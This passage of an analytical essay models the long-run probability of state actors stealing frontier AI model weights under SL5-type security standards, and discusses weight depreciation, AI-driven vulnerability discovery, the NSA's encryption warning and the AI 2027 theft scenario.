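The SL5 advocate holds the shortfall version and implicitly rejects the impossibility version. However, the advocate warned that developers might soon face an attack backed by unprecedented effort, and that SL5 wouldn't be enough to stop it.

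### From two years to twenty

Let h be the probability that someone steals the weights in a given year if nobody has stolen them before. If h is the same every year, the chance that the weights are still safe after T years is (1 − h)^T. Under the advocate's definition, (1 − h)² is between 0.8 and 0.9, so h is between about 5 and 11 percent.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, instead defines SL5 for weights as a 95 percent chance of withstanding an OC5 attempt to steal them in under two months. Two years contain 12 two-month periods. If the attacker has an independent 5 percent chance of success in each, the weights have only a 54 percent chance of going two years without being stolen, even though 95 percent sounds stricter than 80 or 90 percent.

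| Standard the defence just meets | Yearly theft chance | Theft within 2 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent safe over two years | 5% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 80 percent safe over two years | 11% | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 95 percent safe over two months, repeated | 26% | 46% | 95% | 99.8% |

Dean's test can also miss a slow theft. If the compressed weights took 72 days to transfer over a network link, a thief couldn't steal them that way in under two months but could finish during the third month.

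The ten- and twenty-year figures apply only if a top-priority operation is under way the whole time, because both definitions describe the chance of theft while somebody is trying. A leading state can run only a few such operations, so it probably wouldn't keep one aimed at the same developer for twenty years. If it ran one against that developer in only three years out of ten, at 11 percent a year, the ten-year chance of theft would be about 28 percent instead of 67 percent.

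Additional attackers raise the overall chance of theft, as RAND notes. If three states each ran an independent operation with a 10 to 20 percent chance of success over two years, the chance of at least one theft would be 27 to 49 percent. A defence could therefore meet the advocate's standard against each state individually but not against all three together.

### When theft never becomes certain

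RAND also warns that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially over time, so there is no good reason to expect h to stay constant. Suppose it starts at 10 percent and halves every year. The chance that the weights are never stolen is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which approaches about 0.81. That leaves about a 19 percent chance of theft, more than half of it in the first year.

If h, the yearly chance of theft, is always below 1, theft is certain in the long run only if the yearly chances add up to infinity. Chances that start at 10 percent and halve every year add up to only 20 percent, so theft might never happen. A constant 1 percent chance makes theft certain eventually, because the sum grows without limit.

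Yearly chances can also add up without limit even as they fall. Suppose h is 10 percent divided by the number of years so far, giving 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 percent and so on. Theft is then mathematically certain eventually, but its probability is about 31 percent after 20 years and only 53 percent after 1,000. A developer would learn almost nothing about the next decade from a proof of the horizon version in this form.

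A developer can also end the exposure by deleting the weights of a model it no longer needs. If it wants to keep them, it can move them to an offline archive, which is much easier to guard than a model in use.

### Why the years are not independent

Multiplying yearly chances together assumes that each year's outcome is independent of earlier ones. But a defence that held last year is more likely to be a good one, and an attacker who got in last year may still be there.

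Suppose a developer thinks its yearly chance of theft is equally likely to be 1 percent, if its defence is good, or 20 percent, if it is bad. Its chance of theft within ten years is then either 10 percent or 89 percent, which averages to 49 percent. Applying the average yearly chance of 10.5 percent to every year instead gives 67 percent, which is too high. Over 20 years, the correct figure is 59 percent, and the simpler method gives 89 percent. When the quality of a defence is uncertain, compounding the average yearly chance therefore overstates the chance of eventual theft.

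If the developer knew that its weights were still safe after ten years, it could be 89 percent sure that it had the good defence. But many thefts go unnoticed, so developers will rarely know this.

Preparation has the opposite effect. An OC5 operation can spend years on one target, recruiting staff and tampering with equipment before it takes anything. A defence with an 85 percent chance of lasting two years might face a 2 percent risk in the first year and a 13 percent risk in the second. If the risk then stayed at 13 percent a year, the chance of theft within ten years would be about 72 percent, compared with 56 percent if the two-year risk were spread evenly and continued at the same rate. A developer could interrupt the preparation by replacing equipment, changing who has access or rebuilding its network, though an attacker who has recruited an employee might still have a way in after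 all three.

These effects make a twenty-year forecast much weaker than a two-year one. They also make a short test of a new defence less reassuring, because a serious attacker may still be preparing.

### How long stolen weights stay valuable

Weights lose value as better models appear. *Lock Down the Labs*, from the essay series *Situational Awareness*, treats the theft of GPT-4's weights as unimportant and argues that developers need to be able to protect the far more powerful models to come. On that view, a high chance of losing a model after twenty years hardly matters if the model is among the most capable for only one year.

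Most available estimates of a leading model's advantage are between six and 18 months. In November 2026 Amodei said American models were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anyone can download many of the Chinese models, but his estimate wasn't specifically about those, and the best downloadable model may be further behind. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, expected competitors to match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview within six to 18 months of April 2026.

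If a model has a 5 to 11 percent chance of being stolen each year, the chance is 3 to 5 percent over six months and 8 to 15 percent over 18 months, far from certain in either case.

We can also roughly estimate what a late theft is worth. Suppose that h stays at 10 percent forever, which makes theft certain in the long run, and that the weights lose half their value every six months. On average, the thief gets about 7 percent of the value the weights had at the end of training. If the weights take five years to lose half their value, the thief gets about 43 percent. How fast the weights lose value can matter more than whether theft is eventually certain.

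However, a developer that retires one model is already running the next, so a state that wants whichever model is best can keep its spies in place and steal the new one. At an annual chance of 5 to 11 percent, it would have a 41 to 67 percent chance of stealing at least one of the developer's leading models within ten years of continuous effort. The horizon version is therefore much more plausible for frontier weights in general than for the weights of any particular model.

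Some harms also last longer than a model's lead. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays just as dangerous after a better model comes out. The danger falls as governments get better at detecting outbreaks and producing treatments, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that such measures take longer to scale up. A theft also adds less danger once anyone can download an equally capable model, though by then the danger is more widespread.

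Hacking ability probably loses value faster. According to FutureSearch, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious zero-days, including flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic initially gave it to about 40 organisations for defensive work. Once those organisations had fixed the flaws and their users had installed the fixes, a thief with the model would have found fewer easy targets.

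A model that speeds up AI research is harder to judge. Even a brief theft could have lasting effects, because the thief could use the model to build a better one, and use that to build another. The SL5 advocate worried about this kind of model. If research ran ten times faster, two years would be a very long time to hold a lead, and protection for the first few months might matter most.

### How AI changes the yearly chance

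AI makes it easier to find and exploit flaws. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concludes that frontier agents can now find new vulnerabilities on their own. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time from discovering a vulnerability to confirming an exploit at 9.7 months in 2022 and ten hours now. If attackers start work on a flaw when its fix comes out and need only ten hours, a developer that takes a week to install the fix is exposed for nearly the whole week.

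The most capable states' hackers were already years ahead of the public, so those states have less to gain from this than weaker ones. AI may therefore do more to increase the number of states that can mount something like a top-priority operation than to strengthen the states that already can.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws. The oldest flaw that FutureSearch mentions Mythos Preview finding had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and a state could have found it much earlier and kept it secret. When a vendor fixes a flaw like that, every attacker who was saving it loses it. A developer that used AI to check all its own software before a state did could make part of the state's stockpile of secret flaws useless. But states can also use AI to find replacements, and fixing flaws doesn't stop bribery.

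Dean warned that a limit on outgoing data could be safe for one model but too loose for a smaller successor. He expected frontier models to grow until early 2027 and then shrink, as AI found ways to get the same ability from fewer weights.

Whether h rises or falls matters more than its starting point. If it begins at 10 percent and the balance of these effects cuts it by a quarter each year, the chance that anyone ever steals the weights is about 34 percent. If it rises by a quarter each year instead, the chance reaches 60 percent within five years. In its August report, Anthropic expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, and FutureSearch also thought it increasingly likely that attackers would pull ahead. The Frontier Model Forum found that the latest models' progress fitted long-term trends, which should at least help defenders estimate what attackers will be able to do next year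 and plan for it.

### The NSA's encryption warning

The NSA's December encryption warning (NSA, 2026) illustrates both sides of this. It urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later.

If a state has recorded an encrypted transfer of weights between two data centres, it may therefore have a copy that it can't yet use. If breaking the encryption takes five years, the model will have lost its lead, but any danger from the weapons information it contains may remain. Until the state breaks the encryption, the defence could also appear to have worked.

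The NSA's point about hardware is more worrying for the secure sites that Thiergart and colleagues propose. Those sites run only code with a valid digital signature, and a chip checks signatures using a root of trust, a component that all its later checks depend on. The NSA cautioned that the algorithms in such components may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime. If someone learned to forge the signatures, they might be able to load their own software onto every machine of that type until the developer replaced the hardware. One such discovery could raise the yearly chance of theft at many sites at once and keep it high for years. A physically slow cable would still limit how fast a thief could send the weights out.

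None of this shows that anyone has broken the encryption protecting weights. Officials said the danger was neither immediate nor general, and the NSA didn't name the affected systems. In *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI*, Sabin (2026) adds that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on two of the newer standards too, but that this attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical.

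Segal (2026), in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, interprets the announcement as a call to speed up work already known to be necessary. Officials had assumed that quantum computers might break today's systems in five to ten years, and AI may have shortened that window. He also sees the companies' cooperation with the government as a good sign. AI companies found the problems and reported them privately, which gives defenders a head start. The benefit for weights depends on whether chip makers and developers use that head start to replace the affected chips.

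### The theft in "AI 2027"

The best-known prediction of weight theft is in AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, China falls behind in AI software and steals the weights of Agent-2, the most advanced model of a fictional American developer called OpenBrain. Dean's accompanying forecast puts the theft in early 2027. He expected the American government to find out within a month and help OpenBrain improve its defences. He also expected that moving from SL3 to SL5 would take about a year if it were a top priority.

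The story contains one successful theft, but it doesn't support the idea that no defence can work. The yearly chance of theft is high until early 2027, then falls as the government steps in and OpenBrain restricts the connections leaving its data centres. The scenario therefore combines the shortfall version of the claim with a belief that a determined defender could fix the problem within a year or so.

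Dean also reports an anonymous poll at AI security workshops on whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. He describes the answers as a strong consensus and takes them as a sign that current defences are far too weak. If the consensus put the chance of theft at 90 percent, the yearly chance from April 2025 to the end of 2029 would be about 39 percent. This is several times higher than the SL5 advocate's standard, but the two figures are compatible because the poll was about the defences developers were likely to have and the advocate was describing the ones they needed.

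As of early December 2026, the date of the fictional theft hasn't arrived. In April 2026, FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario's timelines, reviewed the first year and found many close parallels, but China's part was "noticeably absent", or at least not publicly known. It took this as evidence against China playing a major role. Later that year American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which is different from the theft of a weight file that the scenario describes.

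Dean's security forecasts have held up fairly well. He expected leading American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to stay at SL2 until 2026 and then reach SL3, mainly by restricting fast connections out of their data centres. Reviews reported in December 2026 placed both companies at or just below SL3, and Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default in spring 2026. This makes his account of the defenders more credible, but it is weak evidence of what China will do.

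The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, used the same plot again in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* China's leading company is more than six months behind, Chinese spies work inside every leading American developer, and a conspicuous cyberattack takes Agent-2's weights. The repetition shows that the group still finds such a theft plausible, but it isn't new evidence that one will happen.

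A 2027 with no publicly known theft would count against Dean's forecast if a real theft were as conspicuous as the fictional one, but a stealthy theft could go unnoticed.
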